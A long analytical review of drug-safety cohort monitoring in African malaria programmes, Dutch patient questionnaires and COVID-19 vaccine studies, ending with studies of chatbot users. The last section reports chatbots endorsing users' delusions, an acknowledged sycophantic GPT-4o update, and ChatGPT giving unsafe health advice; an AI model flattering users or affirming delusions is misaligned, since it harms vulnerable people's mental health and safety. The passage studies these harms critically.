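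In Tanzania, assessing individual cases did not establish whether the medicine or the malaria had caused the events. Assessors considered a link with the medicine possible for 275 of 530 events and unlikely for 252, and lacked the information to judge the other three. They graded none as probable or certain. A course of malaria treatment lasts only three days, so patients stop taking the tablets at about the time the malaria clears. Recovery after stopping a drug is normally evidence that the drug caused the event, but in these patients the end of the malaria could also explain it.

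Patients' own descriptions sometimes give better evidence. Adults in Ghana told Dodoo and colleagues that the weakness they felt after the tablets was quite different from the weakness of malaria. Others became weak or dizzy after every dose. When a symptom returns with each dose, the medicine is more likely to be the cause, but a form with only a box for "weakness" would not record that pattern.

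### Lost patients in Ghana, unusable forms in Tanzania

Dodoo and colleagues ran their study in and around Accra between April and November 2006, before WHO published its handbook. They had planned to compare two medicines, but WHO ended its sponsorship when it decided to recommend only artemisinin-based combinations. The investigators instead followed people who had received any malaria medicine from 24 health facilities.

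Staff reached 2,092 of the cohort's 2,831 patients (74%) after treatment, mostly by telephone. Some patients had given the number of a friend or neighbour, who was not always available. Patients without their own phone may have been poorer, received different medicines or had different illnesses.

The Tanzanian investigators enrolled 8,040 patients at 19 health facilities and lost only 172. They excluded another 1,721 because their forms were incomplete or coders could not read them, for instance because staff had used unfamiliar abbreviations. This left 6,147 patients, or 76%. Tanzania lost almost as large a share of its data to poor paperwork as Ghana lost through patients it could not reach. A reaction that none of the 6,147 patients had could still affect up to about 1 in 2,050 users. With all 8,040 patients, that limit would have been about 1 in 2,700.

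Of the patients reached, 29% in Ghana reported an event, compared with 6% in Tanzania. However, Dodoo and colleagues did not ask about symptoms before treatment, so the Ghanaian figure includes malaria symptoms that had not yet gone. Only about a tenth of their patients had a laboratory diagnosis, and almost a third also received antibiotics, which can themselves cause nausea and diarrhoea. Recent news reports of reactions to the amodiaquine combination may also have made patients more alert to them.

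### Heart tracings in the Eurartesim study

In Tanzania, a 55-year-old woman had a cardiac arrest two days after starting the lumefantrine combination. Assessors judged a link possible because of the timing. Lumefantrine is chemically related to halofantrine, a malaria drug that can delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats. But clinics did not routinely record electrocardiograms for malaria patients, so investigators could not check whether other patients who felt well had this delay.

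European regulators raised the same concern about Eurartesim, a combination of dihydroartemisinin and piperaquine, when they approved it in October 2011, and they required a large safety study after approval. Baiden, Oduro and colleagues (2015) describe the study in *Prospective observational study to evaluate the clinical safety*. It took place in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Mozambique and Tanzania, in districts with the kind of household register that Talisuna and colleagues had recommended.

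The investigators treated 10,925 patients between September 2013 and June 2014 and contacted them about five days later and on day 28. Only 566 patients reported any event. The study excluded pregnant women, people with a personal or family history of certain heart problems, and anyone taking another drug with the same effect on the heart. Staff watched patients take the first dose and told them to take the rest several hours before or after meals. The results are therefore more reassuring about careful use than about the use of tablets bought from a shop without advice.

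#### What the subgroup added

A subgroup had electrocardiograms, or ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The measurement of interest was the QT interval, the time that the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and recover. It is normally shorter when the heart beats faster, so researchers correct for heart rate. Fridericia's formula divides it by the cube root of the time between beats, in seconds:

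corrected QT = QT / RR^(1/3).

An interval above 500 milliseconds (ms) is a warning sign, because it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The investigators had complete recordings for 1,002 patients at four times:

| Time of recording | Average corrected QT | Patients above 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 393 ms | 0 |
| Day 3, before the last dose | 411 ms | 0 |
| Day 3, three to four hours after the last dose | 416 ms | 3 |
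| Day 7 | 399 ms | 2 others |

Baiden and colleagues report a rate of 3 in 1,002 after the third dose. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. Two women exceeded the threshold only on day 7, which brings the total to five. The investigators suggest that changes in heart rate or the time of day may explain these later readings. They took no recordings between days 3 and 7, so they could not tell how long the first three patients had stayed above 500 ms.

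None of the five had symptoms, so the other patients' answers to questions about their health could not have revealed this effect. The ECGs also showed that smaller changes were common. Seventy patients had an increase of at least 60 ms before the last dose, and 89 had one afterwards. Forty-one patients were in both groups, so about 118 people, or 12%, were affected at some point on day 3. The paper concludes that fewer than 10% had such an increase, which is true of each recording separately but not of the two together.

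Some of the increase in the corrected QT interval may have come from recovery rather than the medicine. Patients' average heart rate fell from 105 to 92 beats a minute as their fevers settled, and the size of the increase depends on how researchers adjust for this. Fridericia's formula gives an average increase of 23 ms after the last dose, but Bazett's gives 15 ms. A comparison group on another malaria medicine would have helped to separate the effect of the medicine from that of recovery.

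The subgroup could show a change on the tracing, but it was too small to show how often such a change leads to a dangerous rhythm. Investigators found no such case in the larger cohort. By the rule of three, this puts the risk below about 1 in 3,600, provided they would have recognised a case. Two children died at home on the third day, around when the effect on the heart is greatest. Investigators questioned their families and considered low blood sugar the probable cause in one and severe malaria in the other. These are more likely explanations than the medicine, but such interviews cannot rule out a sudden disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

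### Money, staff and data entry

Dodoo and colleagues estimate that starting a new monitoring programme in Africa costs between $75,000 and $100,000, including a vehicle, equipment and staff. The real cost may well be higher. *Experiences and Lessons From Implementing Cohort Event Monitoring Programmes for Antimalarials* (Suku, Hill and colleagues, 2015) surveyed national centres in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which had run six programmes between them. Every programme took longer than planned and exceeded its budget, by between 11.1% and 63.2%.

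Enrolling patients and typing the forms into a database often took longer than expected, and all four centres had difficulty managing their data. They still found health workers generally willing to take part, and thought the work had improved both their own and the clinics' ability to monitor medicines. The centres were assessing programmes they had run themselves. In Tanzania, which was not among the four, investigators complained that commitment was lacking among staff who already had too many forms to fill in for other programmes.

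Suku and colleagues recommended making event monitoring part of clinics' routine work. This saves money on extra staff, but recording suffers when the clinic is busy. Brasseur and colleagues had already tried this approach in Senegal, where nurses enrolled as many patients as they could manage alongside their other duties. They enrolled 99% of eligible treatments in the first year, but the proportion then fell for several years as their workload grew. The budget did not cover quality control.

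#### Telephone calls instead of home visits

Kukula, Dodoo and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and cost of using mobile phones for capturing drug safety information*, tested a cheaper form of follow-up near Accra in 2011. They enrolled 4,270 patients, 87% of whom could give a phone number. Staff checked that the number worked by ringing it before the patient left the clinic. They later interviewed 2,671 patients by phone and visited 1,453 at home by motorcycle, usually because the patient had no phone or did not answer. Only 79 patients could not be found, a far better result than in the 2006 study.

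A call cost an average of 2.70 Ghanaian cedis. A home visit cost about 4.80 cedis, based on an average distance of 10.7 kilometres and a motorcycle cost of 0.45 cedis per kilometre. The published average of 51.60 cedis per visit is evidently an error, since the lower figure agrees with the investigators' conclusion that visits cost nearly twice as much as calls. The calculation leaves out staff travel time, so telephoning probably saved more than this.

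Kukula and colleagues also concluded that patients reported more events by phone. Calls did produce more events in total, 1,016 against 815 from home visits, but staff phoned far more people than they visited. Per 100 patients, calls produced 38 events and visits 56. A four-minute call may miss some events that patients would mention in person, but the difference could also arise because patients without phones were in poorer health to begin with. Randomly assigning patients with phones to a call or a visit would settle the question.

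### Known reactions, new signals and local skills

*Safety of a fixed-dose combination of artesunate and amodiaquine* (Assi, Aba and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest of these malaria studies, which ran in Côte d'Ivoire from 2010 to 2013. Investigators followed 15,228 malaria episodes treated with the combination, and seventy trained community health workers visited patients at home by bicycle. The work continued despite a civil war. Only 36 episodes were lost to follow-up, partly because the investigators enrolled only people they could expect to find again.

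With this study included, the rates of events vary enormously:

| Study | Events per 100 treatments, lumefantrine | Events per 100 treatments, amodiaquine |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, pilot | 17 | 69 |
| Nigeria, larger programme | 35 | 86 |
| Ghana, mobile phone study | 31 | 52 |
| Tanzania | 9 | – |
| Senegal | – | 31 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | – | 17 |

In each of the three studies that included both amodiaquine and lumefantrine, patients on amodiaquine reported more events. But patients on lumefantrine in Nigeria's larger programme had twice as many events as patients on amodiaquine in Côte d'Ivoire. Most of the Ivorian patients were under six and could not describe a headache, and staff in each country asked about events differently. Investigators can therefore compare medicines within a study, but comparing rates from different studies could easily make the better medicine look worse.

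None of these studies found a previously unknown serious reaction. They came closest with involuntary movements. Dodoo and colleagues recorded two patients with shaking and one with a protruding tongue in 2006, and thought the amodiaquine combination might be responsible. The formal signal, however, came from spontaneous reports. Dodoo and colleagues describe it as the first published safety signal based entirely on such reports from Africa. The official product information now lists dystonia, a disorder of muscle control, as a possible reaction.

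The cohorts could add an estimate of how often it happens. Investigators found two cases among 3,708 patients in Senegal and three among 15,161 treatments in Côte d'Ivoire, a combined rate of about 1 in 3,800 (95% interval roughly 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 11,600). Three of the five patients had also taken traditional remedies, so the medicine may not have been the only cause.

The Senegalese study also found a problem with packaging. Some patients received the two drugs as separate tablets in one blister pack, and nurses usually chose the number of tablets by the patient's age. Nearly half of the patients given this product took too much amodiaquine. Overdosing more than doubled the odds of new or worse symptoms, although the increase was statistically significant only in the years when this product was the main one used. Senegal later adopted a single tablet containing both drugs. A finding like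 this can prevent more harm than discovering a very rare reaction, because health officials can correct the dose.

The studies give good evidence that a single course rarely causes serious harm within a week. They are less informative about later effects. Anaemia may appear up to two weeks after treatment, when most programmes had stopped following up patients, and Nigeria's seven-day pilot ended too soon to record pregnancy outcomes for its 96 pregnant patients. Many African children also take malaria medicines several times a year, but the Ivorian study was unusual in following repeated treatments. It included 1,904 patients who had more than one episode.

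Spontaneous reporting costs less than a cohort and produced the one clear signal about involuntary movements. For a health ministry with little money, a cohort is worth the extra expense when officials are choosing between medicines or need to know how common a reaction is. It is much less worthwhile for discovering rare reactions.

### Other diseases and newer malaria medicines

WHO extended the method to other diseases in which millions of people take the same few medicines. *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antiretroviral medicines* (2009) explains how to use it for HIV treatment, and *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of medicines used in the treatment of tuberculosis* (2012) does the same for tuberculosis. Patients take tuberculosis drugs for months and HIV drugs for life, so one interview after a week is not enough, and staff have to keep in touch with them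 for far longer.

More recently, investigators in Burkina Faso used active follow-up for pyronaridine-artesunate, a newer malaria combination. *Prospective observational study to evaluate the clinical and biological safety profile* (2022) describes how they saw one group of patients on day 7 and contacted them again on day 28. They asked a second group to return to the clinic if anything went wrong.

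## Follow-up by questionnaires to patients in the Netherlands and for COVID-19 vaccines

In the African malaria programmes, health workers asked patients how they had been since treatment. In 2006 Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, began a programme in which patients fill in web questionnaires without a doctor or interviewer. Investigators can question the same person several times over months, but they hear only from people who choose to take part.

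### How Lareb Intensive Monitoring works

Pharmacies identify people collecting a medicine for the first time and inform them about the study. Those who want to take part register online, give an e-mail address and list the other medicines they take. Lareb then e-mails them questionnaires at set times after they start treatment.

Patients can report details that a doctor's notes often omit. Suppose a man starts an antidepressant, feels sick the next day and is well again within a week. He may never mention it to his doctor, or if he mentions it a month later, the notes may record only the date of the appointment. In a questionnaire after two weeks, he can report when the sickness began, how long it lasted, how much it bothered him and whether he stopped the tablets because of it. If he still feels sick, later questionnaires can show whether the problem fades.

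The review *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* gives the example of Lareb's study of pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. The study added information on how soon headaches began and how they changed over time. The review also notes that patients can report the dose they actually take and whether they take a drug for an illness it is not approved for.

Lareb's questionnaires are for patients to report possible reactions to the medicine, whereas the English green form is for reporting all events. Gerard Vaughan's objection that patients find it hard to tell a reaction from an ordinary illness therefore applies to Lareb's method.

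### A study of people starting duloxetine

*Intensive monitoring of duloxetine* (Härmark, van Puijenbroek and van Grootheest, 2012) followed people who had started duloxetine, a drug for depression, anxiety and nerve pain. Patients registered between November 2006 and April 2008, and Lareb sent them questionnaires two weeks, six weeks, three months and six months after they started the drug. It sent a reminder after five days and stopped waiting for that questionnaire four weeks later, but the patient could still answer the next one.

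The 398 people who registered were 3.5% of everyone in the Netherlands who received a first prescription for duloxetine in that period, so the total was about 11,400.

| | People | Share of all first-time users | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time users in the Netherlands | about 11,400 | 100% | – |
| Registered | 398 | 3.5% | 100% |
| Answered at least one questionnaire | 303 | 2.7% | 76% |
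| Reported a possible reaction | 239 | 2.1% | 60% |

Härmark and colleagues do not give the number of people invited. Only some pharmacies took part, so the response rate among those invited was higher than it appears from the table. If those pharmacies served a quarter of all users, about 14% of those invited registered and 11% answered a questionnaire. Whatever the true share, the 76% response rate among those who registered is a poor guide to how well the study represents duloxetine users.

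Of the 303 people who answered, 79% reported a possible reaction. Another 95 registered but never answered, so the figure for everyone registered could be anywhere from 60% to 84%, depending on how many of those 95 had a possible reaction. The same calculation for all first-time users gives a range of 2% to 99%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but narrowing the range with this study's data requires assuming that participants resemble other users.

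Härmark and colleagues suggest two reasons why the figure might be too high. People who had a reaction may have been more willing to answer. Also, about 40% of those asked had already tried another drug for the same illness, and if they had switched because of side effects, they may have been unusually sensitive to such drugs. In another Lareb study, participants were younger than non-responders and took slightly fewer other medicines, but these differences do not show which group had more reactions.

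#### The three signals

Nausea was the most common reaction (26%), followed by dry mouth and dizziness (12% each). Four patients (1.3%) had serious reactions. The investigators also raised three signals:

- **Missed periods** in two women.
- **Electric-shock sensations** in two patients.
- **Urinary problems** in 17 patients, mostly hesitation or a need to go more often.

The evidence on missed periods is weak. The women were 45 and 49, so they may have been approaching the menopause, and one woman's periods returned while she was taking the same dose. The evidence on shock sensations is more convincing. Both patients recovered after stopping the drug, Lareb had three similar spontaneous reports, and related antidepressants were already known to cause the same sensation. The sensation usually occurs when people stop such drugs, but Lareb sent no further questionnaires to patients who had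 stopped, so the study may have missed other cases.

The urinary problems affected 5.6% of respondents, whereas the official product information listed most such problems at 0.1% to 1%. If the true rate was 1%, about 114 of the 11,400 users had the problem, and for self-selection to explain the difference, 15% of them would have had to take part, compared with 2.5% of other users. That could have happened only if many people registered after their problems began. Part of the difference may come from how the problems were classified, because the official information listed dysuria (painful or difficult urination) separately, at 1% to 10%.

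Recovery after stopping the drug is less helpful here. Five of the seven patients who stopped got better, but so did five of the nine who are known to have continued. Eleven of the 17 were men, though men made up only about 30% of the cohort. Only one of these men was taking medicine for an enlarged prostate, but others may have had undiagnosed prostate trouble. A comparison with men starting a different antidepressant would help settle the question.

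The study was too small to find rare reactions reliably. With 303 respondents, there was only a 26% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 user in 1,000.

### COVID-19 vaccines in 13 countries

A much larger European study, the Covid-Vaccine-Monitor, later used Lareb's software. In *Final Study Report for Cohort Event Monitoring (WP1, WP2, WP5)*, Luxi, Riefolo and colleagues (2023) report that investigators in 13 countries recruited newly vaccinated people, mostly at vaccination sites but also through the media. In the Netherlands and four other countries, participants received up to six follow-up questionnaires over six months. Germany used its own phone app, which sent the first questions within hours of the injection and the last after a year. The questionnaires listed common reactions, such as fever and headache, and had an open question about any other suspected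 reaction.

EMA's catalogue entry for the study, *Cohort Event Monitoring of safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), estimated that 57,000 people would take part. At their first dose, 642,290 people joined, but 95% of them were German. Most other countries had to wait for ethical approval and translated questionnaires, and did not start until June or July 2021, when many people had already had their first dose. Belgium contributed only 38 people, and the Drug Safety Research Unit in Britain contributed 228. *Cohort event monitoring of safety of COVID-19 vaccines*, the Italian investigators' account of the project, reports that they enrolled 1,229 people while Italy gave 22.4 million first doses, or about one participant for every 18,000 doses.

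#### People who stopped answering

The total of 642,290 includes only people who completed the first follow-up questionnaire, so it leaves out people who registered but never reported back. Luxi and colleagues count 891 Italians at the first dose, 27% fewer than the 1,229 enrolled, which gives some idea of this loss if both figures cover the same group.

Excluding people who received the Janssen vaccine, which needed only one dose, about 612,400 people could have reported on a second dose, and 466,010 (76%) did. The proportion was 62% for AstraZeneca and 95% for Moderna. If people who felt worst after their first AstraZeneca dose were the most likely to drop out, the second dose would appear milder than it was. But some people may have switched brands or skipped the second dose, and the totals do not distinguish them from people who stopped answering.

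The investigators planned to correct for these losses by giving extra weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out. This works if those who dropped out differ from those who stayed in ways the investigators recorded, such as age, but it cannot correct for a severe reaction that nobody reported.

#### What the rates can and cannot show

After the first dose, 77% of participants reported at least one reaction, most commonly pain at the injection site (58%), fatigue (45%) and headache (38%). Van Hunsel and Kant (2025) report in *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness* that most reactions in the Dutch cohort of more than 27,000 people appeared within 14 hours and cleared up within a few days. Such precise timing would be hard to obtain from medical notes, since few people see a doctor about a sore arm.

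Some of the pooled rates are misleading. After the first dose, 0.7% of participants reported redness at the injection site, compared with 5% after a booster. The German list of reactions differed from the one used elsewhere and may not have included redness. If all 4,575 reports of redness came from the 30,000 participants outside Germany, the rate among them was about 15%. The published rate would then be low because its denominator includes about 600,000 people who were never asked about redness.

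Brands are also difficult to compare because countries gave different vaccines to different age groups. In an earlier analysis of 117,791 participants (*Cohort Event Monitoring of Adverse Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines*), Raethke, van Hunsel and colleagues found that the typical Pfizer recipient was in their seventies, while typical recipients of the other brands were in their forties. Luxi and colleagues estimated that the odds of reporting a reaction fell by 4%, apparently for each additional year of age. At that rate, if 80% of 45-year-olds reported a reaction to a vaccine, only about 54% of 75-year-olds would. Pfizer's vaccine could therefore appear to cause far fewer reactions than AstraZeneca's even if the two caused reactions equally often in people of the same age.

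The analyses disagree about whether people who had already had COVID-19 were more or less likely to have a reaction to the first dose. Luxi and colleagues estimated that a previous infection more than halved the odds. According to Lareb's *Multi-national European cohort event monitoring studies on COVID-19 vaccines*, which summarises later results from nine countries, previously infected people were more likely to report a reaction. The later result is probably right, since Luxi and colleagues also found that previous infection made fever more likely after the first dose.

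### Registering after the injection

Participants could register up to 48 hours after vaccination. Since most reactions began within 14 hours, many people would have known how they felt before deciding whether to join.

Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 vaccinated people feel tired the next day. If 10% of the tired people register but only 5% of the others do, the study enrolls 400 tired people and 300 others. The measured rate of fatigue is 57%, but the true rate is 40%. A larger study would not reduce this error, because the proportions registering in each group would stay the same.

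The same rule could hide severe reactions. Someone who goes into hospital on the evening of the vaccination is unlikely to register for a study the next day. A relative could register for them, according to EMA, but would first have to know about the study.

If most participants registered while waiting for their injection, the distortion would be small. Investigators could check for it by comparing people who registered before the injection with those who registered after. Requiring everyone to register before the injection would remove this problem, but people with nothing to report might still ignore the first questionnaire and be left out of the denominator.

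### How reliable are patients' own reports?

Patients notice some reactions that doctors overlook. For example, most of Lareb's reports of electric-shock sensations come from patients. In less than a year during the pandemic, Lareb also received 17,735 spontaneous reports of menstrual disorders and bleeding after the menopause, and used them to alert the Dutch regulator.

These menstrual reports were spontaneous reports from outside the cohort. Lareb also relied on spontaneous reports for its signals about rare conditions such as blood clots with a low platelet count. Because the Netherlands had a vaccination register, Lareb could compare the number of spontaneous reports with the number of cases expected among everyone vaccinated. If a reaction affects 1 person in 100,000, a cohort of 27,000 has less than a one-in-four chance of including even one case. The cohort was more useful for measuring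 how common the milder reactions were and how long they lasted.

Patients' expectations can also affect what they report. *Adverse Events and Immunogenicity of mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccine among Healthcare Workers* cites a vaccine trial in which 37% of people who received only salt water reported adverse events. Investigators cannot subtract this from the 77% in the European study, because the two studies used different questions and different participants. But some of the European participants would probably have reported headaches or fatigue after any injection. Timing alone does not show which symptoms the vaccine caused, since people are most alert to symptoms in the first day or two.

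#### Checking what patients say

A patient may also misjudge how serious a reaction is. In most countries in the vaccine study, trained staff reviewed reports of serious reactions and could ask for more information if the participant agreed. Germany supplied only the participants' own judgements. *Early Covid-19 Vaccine Monitor* (2022), an interim report, gives a rate of serious reactions of about 0.7% in Germany and 0.2% across the countries where staff reviewed the reports. Germany and the other countries differed in other ways, but the review probably explains much of the gap. This matters for the final figure of 0.5%, which comes mostly from unreviewed German reports.

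Patients seem to be more reliable about long-standing illnesses. *Inflammatory bowel disease patients provide reliable self‐reported medical information* compares patients' answers in the Dutch Biologic Monitor, another programme of web questionnaires, with their records at four hospitals. The investigators judged the answers reliable, but they checked which bowel disease the patients had and which drugs they took, and patients who attend a hospital for years usually know both. The result is much weaker evidence that someone can correctly identify a new heart problem. *Burden of non-serious infections during biological use for rheumatoid arthritis*, from the same programme, relied on patients' suggestions that a drug had caused their infections, which the investigators could not verify.

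A full check would include the records of participants who reported nothing. Suppose 100 of 100,000 participants report heart inflammation, and medical records confirm 40 of these reports. If the records of the other 99,900 contain 20 more cases, participants reported only two-thirds of the real cases. Investigators who checked only the 100 reports would find the 60 false alarms but not the 20 missed cases.

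Records would also cover participants who had died or were too ill to answer. In the duloxetine study, Lareb learned of one death because the patient's wife reported it. Otherwise, he would have looked like any other participant who had stopped replying. During the pandemic, however, the Netherlands had no fast way to link vaccination records to health records. Van Hunsel and Kant note that many other EU countries linked them more effectively.

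## Studies that enrol chatbot users and follow them

Pharmacies could invite a medicine's first-time users to join Lareb's studies, but only the company that runs a chatbot knows when someone first uses it. Outside researchers have therefore looked for chatbot users in other places, such as a support group or websites that pay people to take part in research, and each of these misses different people.

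### Reports of delusions from users and their relatives

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, has collected something close to spontaneous reports about chatbots. Its website has a form for people who believe a chatbot has harmed their mental health or that of someone they know. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that the group received between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

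Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 of the 185 people (55%) had delusions. More than half of these 102 had grandiose beliefs, and about a third believed that others were persecuting them. The most common theme, in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102 accounts, the chatbot reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. A third of all 185 accounts mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, one in six mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide.

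These accounts give clinicians and developers an idea of what to look for, but they cannot show how often such harm happens. According to Morrin and colleagues, 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. The 102 accounts would represent about 10,000 cases of delusions if people reported one case in 100 to the support group, and about a million if they reported one in 10,000.

Some of these people would have become ill even without a chatbot. If 25 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis each year for other reasons, there would be 225,000 new cases a year among 900 million chatbot users. Morrin and colleagues therefore describe their work as preliminary signal detection and do not claim to have estimated a rate or shown a cause.

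The form also affected the results. Relatives and friends had to answer a direct question on whether the person had become isolated, which may help explain why 84% of their accounts mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of users' own accounts. Their form had no question about earlier mental illness, and only 9% of them mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users, so the combined figure of 32% is probably too low. The form also had no question on whether the person had stopped using the chatbot and then recovered, a clue that New Zealand's assessors relied on.

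Most of the 86 accounts that included a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The timing is consistent with the update contributing to the harm, but the group only began collecting these accounts in August 2025. People are more likely to report recent events, and anyone who became ill in January 2026 had only a few weeks to send in an account. The peak could therefore partly reflect when the accounts were collected.

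### New users of a mental-health chatbot

Following people from their first use would supply the count of users that these accounts lack. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. They studied 1,284 people who began using Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, between January and June 2026. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The lead researcher received a stipend from the company, and the remaining researcher discloses payment or funding from sources that include it.

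New users could fill in a short questionnaire in the app every two weeks. The study included people who answered the first questionnaire within seven days of registering and answered again at week 4.

| Question | Scale | Average at start | Average at week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
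| Days out of the home in the past week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 |
| Working with Ash towards agreed goals | 1–5 | 3.38 | 3.64 |
| Having special abilities that others lack | 1–4 | 2.19 | 2.18 |

The last question was a check for grandiose beliefs. The average answer to it did not change, while the other five averages improved slightly.

#### How close this is to an inception cohort

Everyone in the study was a new user, as in an inception cohort. But participants could not answer the first questionnaire until the end of their first session, and some answered it several days later. If the first conversations upset or cheered someone, their starting score already included that effect.

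More seriously, the study left out everyone who did not answer at week 4. The questionnaires were in the app, so a person who deleted Ash after a distressing conversation would never have seen the second one. In prescription-event monitoring, investigators ask the doctor about patients who have stopped the drug as well as those still taking it.

Suppose 5,000 new users had answered the first questionnaire, but 3,716 of them had not answered at week 4. If satisfaction with life had fallen by an average of only 0.17 points among those 3,716, the whole group would have had no average gain.

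The people who remained used Ash heavily. Half used it on at least 19 of the 28 days, and the median total was 39 hours, or about 84 minutes a day. Van Swearingen and colleagues report that a random sample of Ash users used it less over the same period.

The study also did not ask about events in general, so a user who went into hospital or lost a job during the month could report it only indirectly, through a lower score for something like sleep or life satisfaction. The researchers could not have calculated how often such events happened, even if everyone had replied.

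#### What the averages can hide

People probably download a mental-health app when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later without it. Judging by the published figures, a one-point difference in life satisfaction between two participants at the start shrank to about half a point by week 4. If participants typically joined when their satisfaction was one point below usual, this natural recovery could account for the whole half-point gain. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out without a control group.

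The result for grandiose beliefs does not rule out harm to a small share of users. If 13 of the 1,284 participants (1%) had moved from "2" to "4" on that question while nobody else changed, the average would have risen by only 0.02. The margin of error was about ±0.045, so the comparison of averages would have missed them. In drug safety, a reaction that affects 1% of users counts as common. Counting the people whose answers rose sharply, and then contacting them, would be a better check.

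Participants who used Ash on more days improved slightly more. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging regular use may help people more than encouraging longer conversations. This conclusion suits the developer, and the evidence for it is weak. The number of active days explained only about 1% of the remaining differences in scores, and people who already felt that Ash was helping had more reason to come back.

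### People who had already used Character.AI for months

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) spent about a year following users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners or mentors. The researchers recruited 1,182 American users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They enrolled only established users, all of whom had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half for more than a year.

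These were all prevalent users, whose early problems may already have passed. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 100 of them react badly in the first month. If 80 of those 100 stop using it, and 300 of the other 900 stop because they are bored, 620 people remain. A researcher who enrolled those 620 after the first month would underestimate the risk, because only 20 of them (3%) had reacted badly, compared with 10% of everyone who started.

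The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If people stop talking to the chatbot once they make new friends, those who remain will be lonelier than the people who started. The chatbot will then look harmful even if it has no effect.

#### Who came back after a year

Only 439 people (37%) completed the second survey. The researchers could not contact about 704 of the original participants because they were no longer active on Prolific, the survey website. If the researchers could contact all of the other 478, 92% of them replied. Most of the loss therefore came from people leaving Prolific, which may have had little to do with Character.AI.

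Participants who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for these differences by estimating each person's chance of returning, partly from the number of tasks the person had completed on Prolific. The correction depends on assumptions about the people who did not return, and nobody can check those assumptions without contacting them.

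#### Which came first?

Three-quarters of those who returned for the second survey still used chatbots, and people who had used them heavily at the start tended to do so a year later. In the second survey, heavier users reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The researchers suggest that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with friends and family.

They estimated this effect in two steps, using standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in company. One standard deviation more time in company was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in well-being of about 0.024 standard deviations, which would move an average person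 from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers asked about time spent in company only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being. A man might move to a new city, see his friends less, become unhappy and then start talking to a chatbot every evening. His answers would fit the researchers' explanation, even though the chatbot caused neither his isolation nor his unhappiness. The researchers adjusted for well-being in the first survey, which removes some initial differences between people but does not account for changes during the year.

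More frequent surveys would make it easier to tell which change came first. The researchers would also need the dates when the company changed its models or moderation rules, which they did not have. Two people who enrolled a year apart may have used quite different versions of Character.AI.

### Unsafe advice in donated conversations

Unlike these researchers, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed users' conversations, in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, by asking people to donate their ChatGPT histories. They recruited 1,252 active users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their full history, and a program on their own computer removed names and other identifying details before they uploaded it. Participants also gave their age and gender.

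The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, including 15,555 about health. Many participants' histories probably went back to their first conversation, so the researchers could study early use without having enrolled anyone at the time. But the study did not include people who had given up ChatGPT, perhaps after bad advice. The participants were also a convenience sample, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young and male.

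#### How the researchers defined risk

A second AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave each of ChatGPT's replies an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely the reply was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be, and whether the reply included adequate warnings. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers classed scores of 3 or lower as high-risk.

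| Country | Health conversations rated high-risk | Users with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 58.3% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 51.6% | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 58.5% | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The last three columns give the share of conversations rated high-risk for three versions of ChatGPT's underlying model. The figures for users are much higher than those for conversations because a person with many conversations has more chances to get a bad reply. The median user had five conversations about health.

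One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, such as a missing referral to a doctor or an unsafe dose. This supports the ratings, but less strongly than if clinicians had rated the same conversations without knowing the AI's scores. It also does not show how many dangerous replies the AI judge missed.

When the researchers also gave the judge a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations, the share of 5,657 conversations rated high-risk rose from 29% to 45%. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy exercises for muscle tone, and the judge scored the advice 6. The score fell to 1 when the judge was given a profile that included the user's surgery on the small intestine.

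#### Were newer models less safe?

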